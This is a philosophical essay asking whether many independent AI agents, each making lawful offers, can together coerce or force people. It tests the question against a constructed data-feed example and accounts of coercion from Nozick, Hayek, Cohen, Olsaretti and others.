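# Structural Coercion Without an Identifiable Coercer in a Society of AI Agents

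## What is being asked when we ask whether many AI agents can coerce together?

Structural coercion is the disputed idea that an arrangement of many people's choices can coerce someone although none of those people does. People complain, for example, that the economy coerces them into taking a job, or that society coerces them into owning a phone. Philosophers mostly use the word more narrowly, for something one party does to another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the wider use only a few lines at the start. This old dispute now extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that act for someone, for example by dealing, negotiating or refusing. If most firms come to use them, much of what a person can get will depend on many separate decisions by software that works for somebody else.

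In a constructed example, 10,000 people need a service, and 200 providers offer it with 50 places each, so there is exactly one place per person. Each provider has an AI agent that decides alone on what terms to admit applicants. Of the 200 agents, 198 require a continuous feed of the applicant's personal data. They arrived at this policy without conferring, in ways that matter later. No agent lies, breaks a law or threatens anyone. An applicant who objects to the feed could still be refused 198 times before she finds a provider that will admit her without it. The two providers that don't require the feed have 100 places between them, and the other 9,900 places all require it.

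Did anyone coerce the people who end up sharing their data? If not, could the 198 policies together still have coerced them?

### Agents, principals and everyone else

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that can perceive an environment and act on it in a goal-directed and autonomous way. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant for a better mobile phone contract. The assistant fetches a list of contracts, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee.

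The person or organisation that an AI agent acts for is its principal. A non-principal is anyone the agent's conduct affects but whom it does not act for. In the example, each provider is the principal of its own agent, and every applicant is a non-principal of all 200 agents. An applicant who sends out her own agent is both at once, because she is that agent's principal and remains a non-principal of the providers' agents. Her agent may read 200 sets of terms in a second and save her the 198 refusals, but it cannot add to the 100 places that come without the feed.

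In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes giving everyone such an agent. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private bargain if the costs of bargaining were low, and Krier thinks AI agents will make them low. Each person's agent would act as their advocate, using its knowledge of their preferences to strike deals with millions of other agents over traffic, noise or insurance. Public money could pay for a basic agent for those who cannot afford one. The state would still enforce laws and contracts, but most other matters would be settled by voluntary deals.

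The question matters most in an order of that kind, because almost everything in it happens by permitted agreement. Krier gives an example close to the constructed one. If every bar owner decides alone whether to allow smoking, and smoking becomes the default, the social world of non-smokers shrinks. He counts this as a real loss and proposes more negotiation, in which agents put a price on that loss. He also expects the agents of 10,000 residents to be able to form a bargaining coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. The applicants in the constructed example have formed no such coalition.

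Personal AI agents for the general public already exist. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced one "Built for Everyone" in September, and the version in Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) negotiates on the user's behalf and chases refunds, but waits for approval before it makes a purchase. Only 6% of consumers would let an agent buy on its own, though more than half would let one search and compare products, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales*, a trade-press report.

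Most of the evidence on deals with agents on both sides comes from experiments. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees an agent each and a budget of $100. For a week the agents bought and sold the employees' belongings without asking anyone for approval, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model. Those participants got worse prices on average but rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale on which 4 is even-handed). The participants were volunteers from one company and the market was friendly, so the prices are weak evidence about commerce at large. The trial does show that a person can get a worse deal when agents negotiate, without noticing and without a wrong that anyone could point to.

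In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied an even simpler task, booking meetings. Several students' agents each asked a professor's agent for a half-hour meeting. A single agent that knew all the calendars could have found room for everybody. But with five students, each handled in a separate conversation, everyone got a meeting in only 60% of runs. The professor's agent typically gave out slots first come, first served, and turned later students away when it could have moved an earlier booking. The percentage is rough because there were only ten runs per setting, and failing to get a meeting is hardly coercion. Still, the agents were all honest, and together they produced a bad result that none of them had as its goal.

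### Threats and offers

Since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), most philosophers have taken coercion to work through threats, and much of the work has gone into defining what a threat is. This is difficult because threats and offers can have the same form, in which one party will do a certain thing if and only if the other does a certain thing. A robber who will spare someone's life only if they hand over their money is making a threat, but a pharmaceutical company that will supply a life-saving drug only if the customer pays may be making an offer.

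The usual way to tell threats from offers is to compare the proposal with a baseline, meaning how things would stand for the recipient without it. Of the two outcomes, agreeing and refusing, the test looks at the one she likes less. If that outcome leaves her worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer. A robber's victim gets hurt if she keeps her purse, and people who keep their purses do not normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who does not pay for a salesman's holiday package gets no holiday, but people do not normally get free holidays, so the salesman is making an offer.

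Now take any one of the 198 agents. Its proposal to an applicant comes to this:

- if she grants the data feed, the provider gives her a place;
- if she does not, the provider gives her no place.

She would rather have the place, so the second line is the one to compare with the baseline. Before she applied she had no place with this provider, and after a refusal she still has none. The agent, like the salesman, has therefore made her an offer, though perhaps an unwelcome one. So have the other 197 agents that ask for data and the 2 that don't. All 200 agents comply with the rule "never threaten" when it is applied to each one separately. They also comply with the starting point for oversight that Gabriel and colleagues suggest, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do.

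A different baseline could change this verdict, and the choice of baseline is the weak point of the method. Nozick spoke of the "normal or natural or expected" course of events, but what people can predict sometimes differs from what they can morally expect. He imagines a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to what usually happens but a threat relative to how the slave ought to be treated, and hardly anyone doubts that the second reading is right. Similarly, if the applicants had a moral right to the service without giving up their data, every one of the 198 refusals would leave them below the baseline, and all 198 agents would be threatening them. The verdict of "no threat" therefore assumes that no provider owes anyone a place on other terms. It also matters that the applicants are newcomers,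 because a provider that expelled an existing customer for refusing the feed would be taking away something she could expect to keep.

Some philosophers have tried to distinguish threats from offers without a moral baseline. Michael Gorr uses the recipient's own preferences to determine what counts as normal. The applicants would surely prefer a place without the feed, so on his view the demand for data looks like a threat. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would also prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off people who do not pay would be threatening them too. That is reason enough to reject his view. David Zimmerman's proposal is more promising. He holds that an offer can coerce when the one who makes it also keeps the recipient from something better, like an employer who offers starvation wages on an island and stops the inhabitants from building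 boats. But none of the 198 providers stops anybody from going to the other two, so none of them meets his condition.

All these tests examine one proposal and hold the rest of the world fixed, and for any one of the 198 agents the rest of the world includes the other 197 demands for data. An applicant may find the feed required nearly everywhere, but the test at each provider treats that as background. If one of the 198 dropped its demand, 9,850 places would still require the feed. Rules now in preparation seem to have the same narrow focus. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic is drafting negotiation norms for its agents. The questions it mentions, when an agent should go back to its user and how far it should distrust the other side's AI, both concern one negotiation at a time.

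### Coerced, forced, unfree, dominated

Even if nobody coerces the applicants, something close to coercion may be happening to them, so it helps to distinguish coercion from related concepts. To coerce someone, in the standard sense, is to get them to do something by threatening to make them worse off. Someone is forced to do something when they do it because they have no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone made a threat. Someone is unfree to do something when that option is not actually open to them. Someone is dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere with their choices and that they do not control, even if its holder never uses it.

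One of these can occur without the others. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti points out that a bluffing robber removes none of his victim's real options, yet she acts involuntarily because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. A teenager with rich parents may have many options and still live under her parents' power. An applicant who takes the feed because the 100 other places are gone has plausibly been forced to. Whether she has also been coerced depends on whether the disputed idea of structural coercion is sound, though much of her complaint may still stand if it is not.

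### Three reasons to say no

The case against calling this coercion rests on three claims: nobody intends the result, nobody violates a right, and each person could find a way out. Employers and their defenders have long given similar answers to the charge that workers are forced to sell their labour. Any one of these claims is enough to show that the 200 agents do not coerce the applicants, if the claim is true and coercion requires the element said to be missing. Anyone who thinks the applicants are coerced therefore has to answer all three.

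Nozick's definition of coercion begins with a coercer who aims to keep someone from doing something. Each of the 198 agents aims to get its applicant to hand over data, but none aims to leave the applicant with almost nowhere else to go. An intention to influence cannot be what distinguishes a coercer, because salesmen also try to change what their customers choose. The question is whether coercion requires someone who intends the victim to have no alternatives, or whether it is enough that other people's choices have left her with none.

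Alan Wertheimer is the best-known defender of the appeal to rights. His book *Coercion* (1987) sets two conditions. The proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Many of the 9,900 may well meet the second condition. The first is not met, because the example stipulates that no provider owes anyone a place without the feed. But if coercion requires that someone has already done wrong, a set of individually rightful refusals cannot be coercive, however few alternatives they leave. This may be a fact about force and coercion, or only a consequence of how Wertheimer chose to define the word.

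Two providers will take people without the feed, so any one applicant could avoid it by being among the first hundred to reach them. Krier makes this type of argument about the companies that will supply personal agents, saying that a user who dislikes one company's rules is "not a captive" and can take their business to a competitor. The argument is strong when the competitor has room for everyone who wants to leave. In the example, the competitors have room for only 100 of the 10,000 people, and the hundredth applicant shuts out the rest merely by applying, so each applicant can escape the feed only as long as most of the others do not try.

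## Does coercion require a coercer?

Nobody intends the result, but this counts against the applicants only if coercion requires someone to intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes coercion both as a technique that some people use on others and as a kind of reason why people act as they do. Someone who says "I was coerced" may therefore be accusing another person of a wrong, excusing her own actions, or both. She may have an excuse even if there is nobody to accuse.

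Both uses can occur in the constructed example. Suppose an applicant accepts the data feed after the 100 places without it have gone, and the feed also picks up the conversations of her flatmate, who never agreed to it. She is making an accusation if she protests to the providers, and offering an excuse if she answers her flatmate's protest by saying she had no choice.

### Why a coercer might be necessary

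Nozick's 1969 essay gives the best-known list of conditions. In simplified form, a person P coerces another person Q when all of these hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to this claim, P will respond to A in a way that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly to make it less likely that P will carry out what P announced.

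If P is one provider's AI agent and A is keeping one's data to oneself, all six conditions, read literally, can hold. The agent aims to get the data and tells the applicant that she will have no place without it. She believes this and shares the data partly to avoid a refusal. Even if software cannot aim at anything, the provider it acts for certainly wants the data. But a salesman who wants payment also meets the six conditions, and measured against the baseline, both he and the agent are only making offers. So each of the 198 cases has a party with an intention but no threat.

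When 198 of the 200 sets of terms require data sharing, an applicant who reads them all can work out that she must share her data or almost certainly go without the service. Nobody communicated or intended this ultimatum, though it may well feel like a threat. No one therefore fills the role of P, the coercer, in Nozick's account. On that account nobody has coerced her, so she can't accuse anyone of coercion or plead it as an excuse to her flatmate.

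The fifth condition oddly implies that an applicant who refuses the feed and goes without the service has not been coerced, even if there was a coercer, because she did not give in. She may have lost more than anyone who shared their data. Nozick's conditions do not cover her because they are about what the coercer gets the victim to do.

The economist Friedrich Hayek also held that coercion requires a coercer, but for a different reason. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he observed that we can say circumstances compelled us to do something, but saying that we were coerced presupposes a human agent. A coercer threatens someone with harm to make her act for the coercer's purposes instead of her own. Hayek thought this bad because the victim can no longer use her own knowledge to pursue her own aims, and becomes part of somebody else's plan. A climber who has fallen into a crevasse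 is not part of anyone's plan, so she is "unfree" only in a figurative sense.

Hayek applied this even to hard cases. He held that a man who takes a distasteful job at a very low wage because his family would otherwise starve is not coerced by his employer or anyone else, as long as nobody put him in that position to make him do something. The effect on his freedom is then the same as that of a fire or a flood. Hayek had a good reason to define coercion narrowly. He quoted a reviewer, Bertram Willcox, who held that every free seller coerces buyers by setting a price, since they must pay it, do without or go elsewhere. By that standard all 200 providers coerce, including the two that do not ask for data, because they too set terms, so the standard cannot identify what is wrong with the other 198.

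Hayek later added, in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, that the coercer's action must leave the victim in a position she regards as worse than if he had not acted. Someone who merely adds to her options does not coerce her, however high the price. This is a strong argument that the providers do not coerce anyone. If all 198 vanished, only 100 places would remain and 9,900 people would have no service, so the 198 have improved things even when we take them together.

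But Hayek made an exception that is hard to reconcile with this. If one person owns the only spring in an oasis, and people settled there expecting water at a reasonable price, he can coerce them by demanding whatever he likes. Yet the owner also adds to their options, since without his spring they would have no water. Hayek conceded that the exact distinction may be difficult to state. He explained that people regard such services as rights they can count on, so refusing them except on unusual terms harmfully changes their surroundings. This explanation relies on what the settlers are entitled to expect. It cannot rest on the owner's intention alone, because a portrait painter who insists on a very high fee also intends to get it, and Hayek did not think the painter coerces anyone.

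Hayek relies on competition to protect people from such owners. When many people can supply what someone needs, she does not depend on any one of them. The applicants can turn to 200 providers, but 198 of these make the same demand, so not depending on any one provider does not free an applicant from the demand. Hayek's remedy for a monopolist, requiring the same terms for every customer, would not help them either, since each of the 198 already treats all applicants alike. Hayek was worried about arbitrary treatment by a particular person, which the applicants do not face.

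Wertheimer's account also needs someone in particular to make the threat. He developed it from American legal reasoning about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and searches, where there is normally another party whose conduct a court can judge. His second condition, that the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in, is more useful for deciding when to excuse someone. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but few would accept it as an excuse for murder. Similarly, the loss of a service she needs might excuse the applicant for letting the feed record her flatmate, but not for something much worse. Wertheimer requires both conditions, so this still does not count as coercion on his account. But whether she deserves the excuse seems to depend on how bad her alternatives were, and it is hard to see why it should also depend on whether somebody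 had wronged her.

### Why her situation might be enough

In "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man at a fork in the road. In one version, someone on the hillside threatens to start an avalanche if he takes the left-hand path. In another, the man sees that natural conditions will bring an avalanche down on that path. In both, he takes the right-hand path because he cannot resist his desire to live. Frankfurt argued that the man acts no more freely in one version than in the other, and that his responsibility depends on how the desire to avoid the danger moves him to act, not on where the danger comes from. For Frankfurt, reserving the verb "coerce" for what people do is only a convenience of terminology. He attributed people's greater resentment of threats than of natural obstacles to pride or a sense of injustice.

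This is a good argument about excuses, but it is much less useful for accusations, because the man in the second version has nobody to complain to. It also does not settle all 9,900 cases the same way. Some of the 9,900 may need the service so badly that they cannot hold out, while others would have shared their data for a small discount. Frankfurt would have to ask about each one's motives, and the number of providers that demand the feed would matter only through its effect on each of them.

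Jon Elster, a social theorist who wrote on Marx, has terms that suit the example better. Dymski and Elliott (1992) report in *Roemer vs. Marx* that he defined force as constraints that leave no room for choice, and coercion as something stronger that also requires an intentional agent. Taken strictly, his definition of force would cover very few workers, since most could survive somehow without a job. So he proposed a weaker reading of Marx's claim that workers are forced to sell their labour. On this reading, a worker is forced when the wage on offer is better than the alternative and the alternative is below some critical level.

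These two conditions carry over easily. An applicant is forced to accept the feed if a place with the feed is better than her alternative and that alternative is unacceptably bad. Once the 100 other places have gone, her alternative is to go without a service she needs, so both conditions plausibly hold. The requirement that the offer be an improvement also answers Hayek's point about added options. The 198 providers make the applicants better off than they would be with no providers, but someone can still be forced to take an offer that makes her better off. Where the critical level lies is disputed, and if the service is only a convenience, nobody is forced.

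Elster's distinction lets us say that the applicants are forced but not coerced. Writers have not always kept the two apart. John Stuart Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion", which no particular person exerts, and thought that shutting people out of earning a living could silence them as effectively as prison. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, he seems to have meant much the same by "coercion" and "interference", so his choice of word is weak evidence that coercion doesn't require a coercer.

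### Cohen's search for the people behind a structure

In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a version of Marx's claim that workers are forced to sell their labour, and answered the objection that nobody forces them. One of his answers was that an economic structure affects people only through what other people do in it. It does so when owners exercise their economic powers in the standard way, by hiring, refusing to hire and setting terms, even if no owner means to force anyone.

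In the example, the standard exercise of a provider's powers is to admit people on its own terms and turn away the rest, as the 198 agents do. Comparing them to a flood is misleading because each of them could change its policy tomorrow. So if the demand for a forcing agent only means that the constraint must come from people and not from natural events, Cohen has met it.

If the demand is for a coercer, Cohen has not met it. Each of the 198 agents contributes to the shortage of alternatives, but none of them creates it alone. A footnote in Ehring's *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (1989) lists further replies by Cohen, including the suggestion that workers who leave their class, and so use up the ways out, could be the human agents who close off escape for the rest. Here, those workers correspond to the 100 applicants who got the places without the feed. They helped leave the others without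 an alternative, but it would be absurd to call them coercers, because they only took what everybody wanted, and contributing to a constraint is too common to be enough for blame.

Cohen's other main answer was that deliberate action, above all by the state, upholds the structure. This supplies a coercer in the standard sense, because the state is a single agent that acts on purpose. It enforces the providers' right to exclude people and threatens anyone who tries to use the service without permission. Krier's proposed order would rely on this kind of enforcement.

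It is hard to say what the state coerces the applicants into doing. It stops them from taking the service without a provider's agreement, whether or not that agreement involves data, and it would enforce the same rules if all 200 providers dropped the feed. Nozick raised a similar puzzle in 1969. If P coerces Q into doing A, and B and C are the only ways of doing A, does P coerce Q into doing B when she picks B? Here A is getting a provider's permission, B is accepting the feed, and C is finding one of the 100 other places. Nozick left such questions open, and this example does not make them easier to answer.

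Hayek would say no. General laws that people know in advance are mostly information about what will happen if they act in certain ways. Someone who can avoid the penalty need never be coerced, and can plan around such laws as she plans around natural obstacles. This is plausible about the ban on using a service without permission, but less comforting to someone whose only legal way to get the service, once C is full, is to do B. Still, it seems wrong to say that the state coerces her into sharing data when it would be just as satisfied if she didn't. More accurately, the state coerces her into respecting the providers' terms, and 198 providers independently chose terms that include the feed. On this account, many parties contribute to her sharing data, but the state is the only coercer, and it does not coerce her into sharing.

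### Subordination with no one above

Adam Lovett's *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (2024) argues that coercion is wrong because it subordinates its victim, as when a mugger with a gun puts her under his power. The paper does not try to define coercion. Lovett rejects the idea that the wrong lies simply in having fewer decent options. A hiker lost on a cold night may have to burn her banknotes to start a fire, and she loses her money just as a mugging victim does, but she is not in an unequal relationship with the weather. Nor do people generally wrong others by narrowing their options. A job applicant may leave a rival with only one or two good alternatives, and a new coffee shop may put an old one out of business, without wronging them.

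Both points are a problem for the applicants. The 198 providers look like competitors who narrow other people's options as they pursue their own business, and a pattern in their policies is not a party to a relationship.

On Lovett's definition, one person has power over another to the extent that trying to get her to do something makes her more likely to do it, and the power is greater the easier it is to use. Suppose that everyone would prefer a place without the feed and that the 100 such places are assigned by lot among 10,000 people. An applicant then has a 1% chance of getting one. If a single provider dropped its requirement, there would be 150 places and her chance would be 1.5%, so each provider's requirement makes her half a percentage point more likely to end up sharing her data. If all 198 dropped it, her chance would rise to 100%. Together the requirements make a difference of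 99 percentage points, but no provider accounts for more than half a point, and the 198 are not trying to do anything together. Whether scattered agents can jointly hold such power is a separate dispute, but on Lovett's definition nobody here has tried to use it.

She may still become subordinate to somebody later. Once all 10,000 places are taken, she has nowhere else to go. If her provider then asks for something more, such as a second feed, it will very probably get it, and she can do little in return. Lovett holds that power over someone is objectionable while it lasts, even if things even out later. He allows that people can give up their claim against such power, as students do with a professor or patients with a doctor, but only if they had decent alternatives. An applicant who accepted the feed because she would otherwise have had no service may not have had any, so her provider can't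 simply point out that she agreed. On this account, the shortage of alternatives may not be a wrong in itself, but it can undermine the consent that would have made one provider's power acceptable. Her complaint is against her own provider, and it holds even if the provider never asks for more, since Lovett objects to the unequal power as well as to its use.

### What would change if one company owned them all

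To compare the verdicts, suppose a single company buys the 198 providers and keeps the requirement at all of them, while the other two providers stay independent. Applicants face the same terms as before. The only difference is that one owner now controls every provider that requires the feed.

| View | With 198 separate providers | With one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick (1969) and Wertheimer | Not coerced, because each proposal is an offer | Still not coerced, because it is still an offer |
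| Hayek | Not coerced, though circumstances may compel them | Coerced, if the service is indispensable and they could count on normal terms |
| Frankfurt | As unfree as under a threat, if the need is irresistible | The same |
| Elster | Forced, if going without is bad enough, but not coerced | Forced, and arguably coerced, since there is now an intentional agent |
| Cohen | Forced, through many owners' ordinary choices | Forced, mainly through one owner's choices |
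| Lovett | Barely under the power of any one provider when they apply | Under the power of the owner |

The presence of a coercer can change the verdict for Hayek, Elster and Lovett, but not for Nozick and Wertheimer. Nozick and Wertheimer also define coercion as something one party does to another, but they would deny that the applicants are coerced even if a single owner set a single policy, because the applicants lose nothing they had or had a right to. Someone who wanted to persuade them otherwise would gain little by finding a coercer and would have to argue about what providers owe people.

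Both columns of the table have some merit. Those who look only at the applicant's situation cannot explain why the purchase should worry her. It should, because a single owner could impose a worse demand on 9,900 people in one decision. But her objection to the feed is as good before the purchase as after it. She has the same data to lose, the same alternative of going without, and the same excuse to give her flatmate. The objection requires only that she was forced, whether or not anyone intended it. It would fail, however, if Nozick was right in his later claim that people who act within their rights cannot force anyone.

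## Can people be forced when everyone acts within their rights?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that people are not forced when everyone acts within their rights. His defence of a minimal state and an unregulated market relies on market exchanges being voluntary, and he knew that many readers would deny this of a worker who takes a bad job because everything else is worse. He answered that it depends on what limits her alternatives. If facts of nature limit them, she still acts voluntarily, just as someone who would rather fly somewhere unaided can walk there voluntarily. If other people limit them, whether she acts voluntarily depends on "whether these others had the right to act as they did", not on how bad her alternatives are. This is a moralised account of force, on which nobody is forced unless somebody acts wrongly or violates a right.

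### Twenty-six couples

Nozick's example has 26 men, A to Z, and 26 women, A′ to Z′, who all want to marry. The women all rank the men in the same order, and the men all rank the women in the same order. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A and A′ prefer each other to anyone else, and they marry.
2. B would rather have married A′, and B′ would rather have married A, but those two are taken. B and B′ marry. They do so voluntarily even though each would have preferred someone else, because that other person had every right to refuse.
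3. The same thing happens to each couple in turn, and each has fewer options than the couple before.
4. Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other 25, but nobody has wronged them. They too marry voluntarily, even if they think staying single would be much worse.

In Nozick's next example, Z is a worker who must take a job or starve, because the choices of everyone from A to Y have left him no other option. He holds that Z works voluntarily as long as A to Y each acted voluntarily and within their rights. To find out whether they did, we ask the same question about Y, then about X, and so on back to A.

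The providers may set terms for the places they own, and the first hundred applicants take nothing that anyone else had a claim to. Each of the other 9,900 is then in Z's position, and by Nozick's reasoning she shares her data voluntarily. The same reasoning would apply if all 200 providers required the feed, and whether she stood to lose a convenience or her home.

Nozick knew that this could seem harsh. Earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he grants that people with better opportunities can impede others, who would have done better if those people had not existed, but he thinks this is nothing like theft. He imagines that his future wife had turned down another suitor for him, and asks, "Against whom would the rejected suitor have a legitimate complaint?" He also denies that people have a general right to be in a certain material condition. Such a right could be met only with things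 that already belong to somebody, and the owners' rights leave no room for it. An applicant therefore cannot answer him by claiming a right to the service on better terms.

Nozick's argument is weakest where it moves from B to Z. B has lost an option he would have preferred, and hardly anyone thinks that this alone makes a choice involuntary. The worker has lost every way of staying alive except one. To show that the worker's choice is voluntary, Nozick needs the much stronger claim that it never matters how bad the remaining options are, and the example of the couples does not support it. The example also gains much of its appeal from being about marriage, which we are certain everyone may refuse. That certainty shows that A to Y did nothing wrong, but Z may still have had no acceptable alternative.

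### The rightly imprisoned criminal

Cohen's reply starts from the ordinary sense of "forced". We can establish that someone has no acceptable alternative before we ask who is to blame. Nozick can agree that the worker has no acceptable alternative, but he denies that the worker is forced unless an injustice helped bring this about.

Cohen rejected this extra condition in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" with an example. If a court rightly sends a criminal to prison, nobody violates his rights by keeping him there. The moralised account then implies that he is not forced to be in prison, which is absurd.

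A defender of Nozick could reply that his account is about actions, and that a man behind a locked door isn't acting at all. But suppose the convict is still at home, and reports to the prison on the appointed day because the police will otherwise fetch him. He is acting, and the people who limit his choices have a right to do so, so on Nozick's account he goes to prison voluntarily. This is a good reason to reject the account, at least as an account of what people ordinarily mean by force.

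The moralised account also causes trouble for libertarians. Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, but his account implies that people pay a just tax voluntarily. A libertarian would therefore have to show that a tax is unjust before saying that it forces anyone, and could not argue that it is unjust because it forces people.

In *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, Wysocki (2020) takes up a similar complaint that Cohen made about the defence of markets. If we define a free market as one in which nobody violates anyone's rights, and unfreedom as a violation of rights, then a free market contains no unfreedom, but only by definition. Wysocki points out that socialists could do the same by stipulating that people are free to do only what is compatible with socialism.

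Wysocki also borrows an argument from Serena Olsaretti about how rights change hands. If someone takes your computer without asking and then pays £10 a week into your bank account, he has violated your rights, though the same payment would have been rent if you had agreed. So to know whether anyone violated a right, we need to know whether the owner agreed voluntarily.

This creates a problem for Nozick's verdict on the data feed. Suppose an applicant has a right to keep her personal data to herself. A provider that collects it respects this right only if she gave the data up voluntarily. On Nozick's account, she gave it up voluntarily only if the people who limited her options, including this provider, acted within their rights. So to find out whether the provider respected her rights, we would already need to know whether it did.

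A follower of Nozick can avoid the circularity by treating a simpler fact as enough for consent, for example that the person knew the terms and agreed to them without anyone threatening to take what was already theirs. This answer is workable, but it makes voluntariness depend partly on facts about the person's situation and not only on rights. It is hard to see why a lack of alternatives should not be one of those facts.

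### Free to leave, but staying against one's will

Olsaretti (1998) argued in *Freedom, Force and Choice* that the libertarian case for markets rests on moralised definitions of both freedom and voluntariness. Her own account separates the two concepts, so someone who is free to refuse may still act involuntarily because they have no acceptable alternative.

She illustrates the difference with two cities, which Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells:

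- Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody prevents her from leaving, but she would die on the way, and that is why she stays. She is free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily.
- Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a wire fence that nobody can get through. She is unfree to leave, but she is happy there and stays voluntarily.

The distinction breaks Nozick's argument at a particular point. Hirose, in a review of *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, Olsaretti's book of 2004, sets out the reasoning that she attacks. Applied to a worker and an employer, it goes like this:

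1. If the employer acts within his rights, he does not infringe the worker's rights.
2. If he does not infringe her rights, he does not make her unfree.
3. If he does not make her unfree, she acts voluntarily.
4. So if the employer limits her choice while acting within his rights, she still acts voluntarily.

Olsaretti rejects the third step, and she can do so without disputing Nozick's definition of freedom, because a worker whom nobody has made unfree may still take a job only to avoid starving.

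An applicant who has missed the 100 places is in much the same position as Daisy. Nobody prevents her from going without the service. But if going without is unacceptable, and she takes the feed for that reason, she does not take it voluntarily, even if the providers acted within their rights. Her reason matters because, as Bornschein (2022) points out in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, on Olsaretti's account someone who would have taken the same job even with good alternatives takes it voluntarily. Likewise, some of the 9,900 may not mind the feed, and they are no more forced to accept it than Wendy is forced to stay at home.

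Whether someone acts voluntarily depends on their reasons, and so also on their beliefs. Colburn describes a bank manager, Grace, who thinks a robber's gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. The gun is loaded, so she has no acceptable alternative, but she still acts voluntarily because that isn't why she opens the safe. Conversely, an applicant who wrongly believes that all 200 providers require the feed may accept it involuntarily even though a place without it is still open.

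Olsaretti judges whether alternatives are acceptable by an objective standard, and suggests using the person's well-being. Otherwise, as Colburn observes, a guest who regards champagne as the only acceptable drink could say he was forced to drink it. Colburn proposes a stricter version: an option is unacceptable only if it involves a serious harm, to the person or to those whose well-being she treats as her own, that we could not reasonably expect her to bear. An option does not become unacceptable just because another is far better. In her reply, also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts his point about beliefs but thinks the moral character of the options should count too.

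The two versions would treat some applicants differently. Suppose a carer could easily manage without the service herself but would fail the strangers in her charge by giving it up. On Colburn's version she accepts the feed voluntarily, but on Olsaretti's her acceptance could be involuntary. Colburn has a good reason for his restriction. Without it, a strong swimmer who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby, because he thinks any other course unacceptable, would be acting involuntarily.

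Olsaretti concludes that libertarians who care about voluntary choice should support regulation and a public safety net, because these give everyone acceptable options. Bornschein replies that libertarians could accept her account of voluntariness and still reject both policies. They require consent mainly for interfering with someone, and taxation interferes with the taxpayer, while letting someone starve, however reprehensible, does not interfere with that person. At most, her account would imply that courts should not enforce contracts that people made because they had no acceptable alternative. Refusing to enforce such contracts could harm the poor, who find it hard to borrow cheaply where lenders cannot rely on the courts. A union contract with compulsory dues would also become unjust if the workers had nowhere else to go, even though it raised their pay.

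Bornschein's worry about contracts also applies to the applicants. If a court cancelled the 9,900 data agreements because they were not voluntary, the feeds would stop, but the providers might then withdraw the places. So even if we establish that the applicants were forced, we still have to work out what would help them.

Olsaretti also suggests that for a forced exchange to be unjust, one party must have intentionally and avoidably contributed to the other's being forced. In her example, a guide meets a lost traveller in the desert. He does nothing unjust by letting her follow him out, even though she has no alternative, but he acts unjustly if he lets her follow only on condition that she work for him for ten years at subsistence wages. Bornschein objects that the guide did not cause her to be lost, but this seems to miss the point, because the guide did choose the terms.

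Each of the 198 providers has also chosen its terms and could have asked for something else. If one of them dropped the feed, 50 more people could avoid it, so its contribution is avoidable and not negligible. But the guide knows that the traveller depends on him alone, whereas a provider may reasonably think of itself as one of 200. It is therefore doubtful that a provider contributes intentionally to anyone's being forced, and this condition for an unjust exchange may not be met in any of the 198 cases. The applicants could still be forced, because Olsaretti's definition of a forced choice includes no condition about anyone's intentions.

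### Force in the structure of ownership

In "Exploitation, Force, and the Moral Assessment of Capitalism" (1987), the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman argued that force can be built into the structure of ownership. If some people own all the land and machines, everyone else has to work on the owners' terms, without any owner needing to threaten them. Reiman calls this structural coercion. It challenges Nozick, who takes the system of rights as given and asks only whether each person acts within it. If the system itself forces people, checking everyone's conduct against its rules won't reveal the force.

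The idea fits workers better than it fits the applicants. The 200 providers own all the places, so an applicant would have to accept some provider's terms even if none of them asked for data. Ownership explains why providers can set terms, but not why 198 of them set the same term.

Sixty-four years earlier, the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had described how the law gives owners this leverage. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to protect property and enforce contracts but otherwise leave most people to bargain as they liked. Hale replied that a state that protects property does much more than prevent violence, because it also stops people from peacefully using a thing without the owner's permission. The owner can lift this ban for anyone he likes, so people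 will do things for him in return, such as paying five cents for a bag of peanuts or doing disagreeable work for a low wage.

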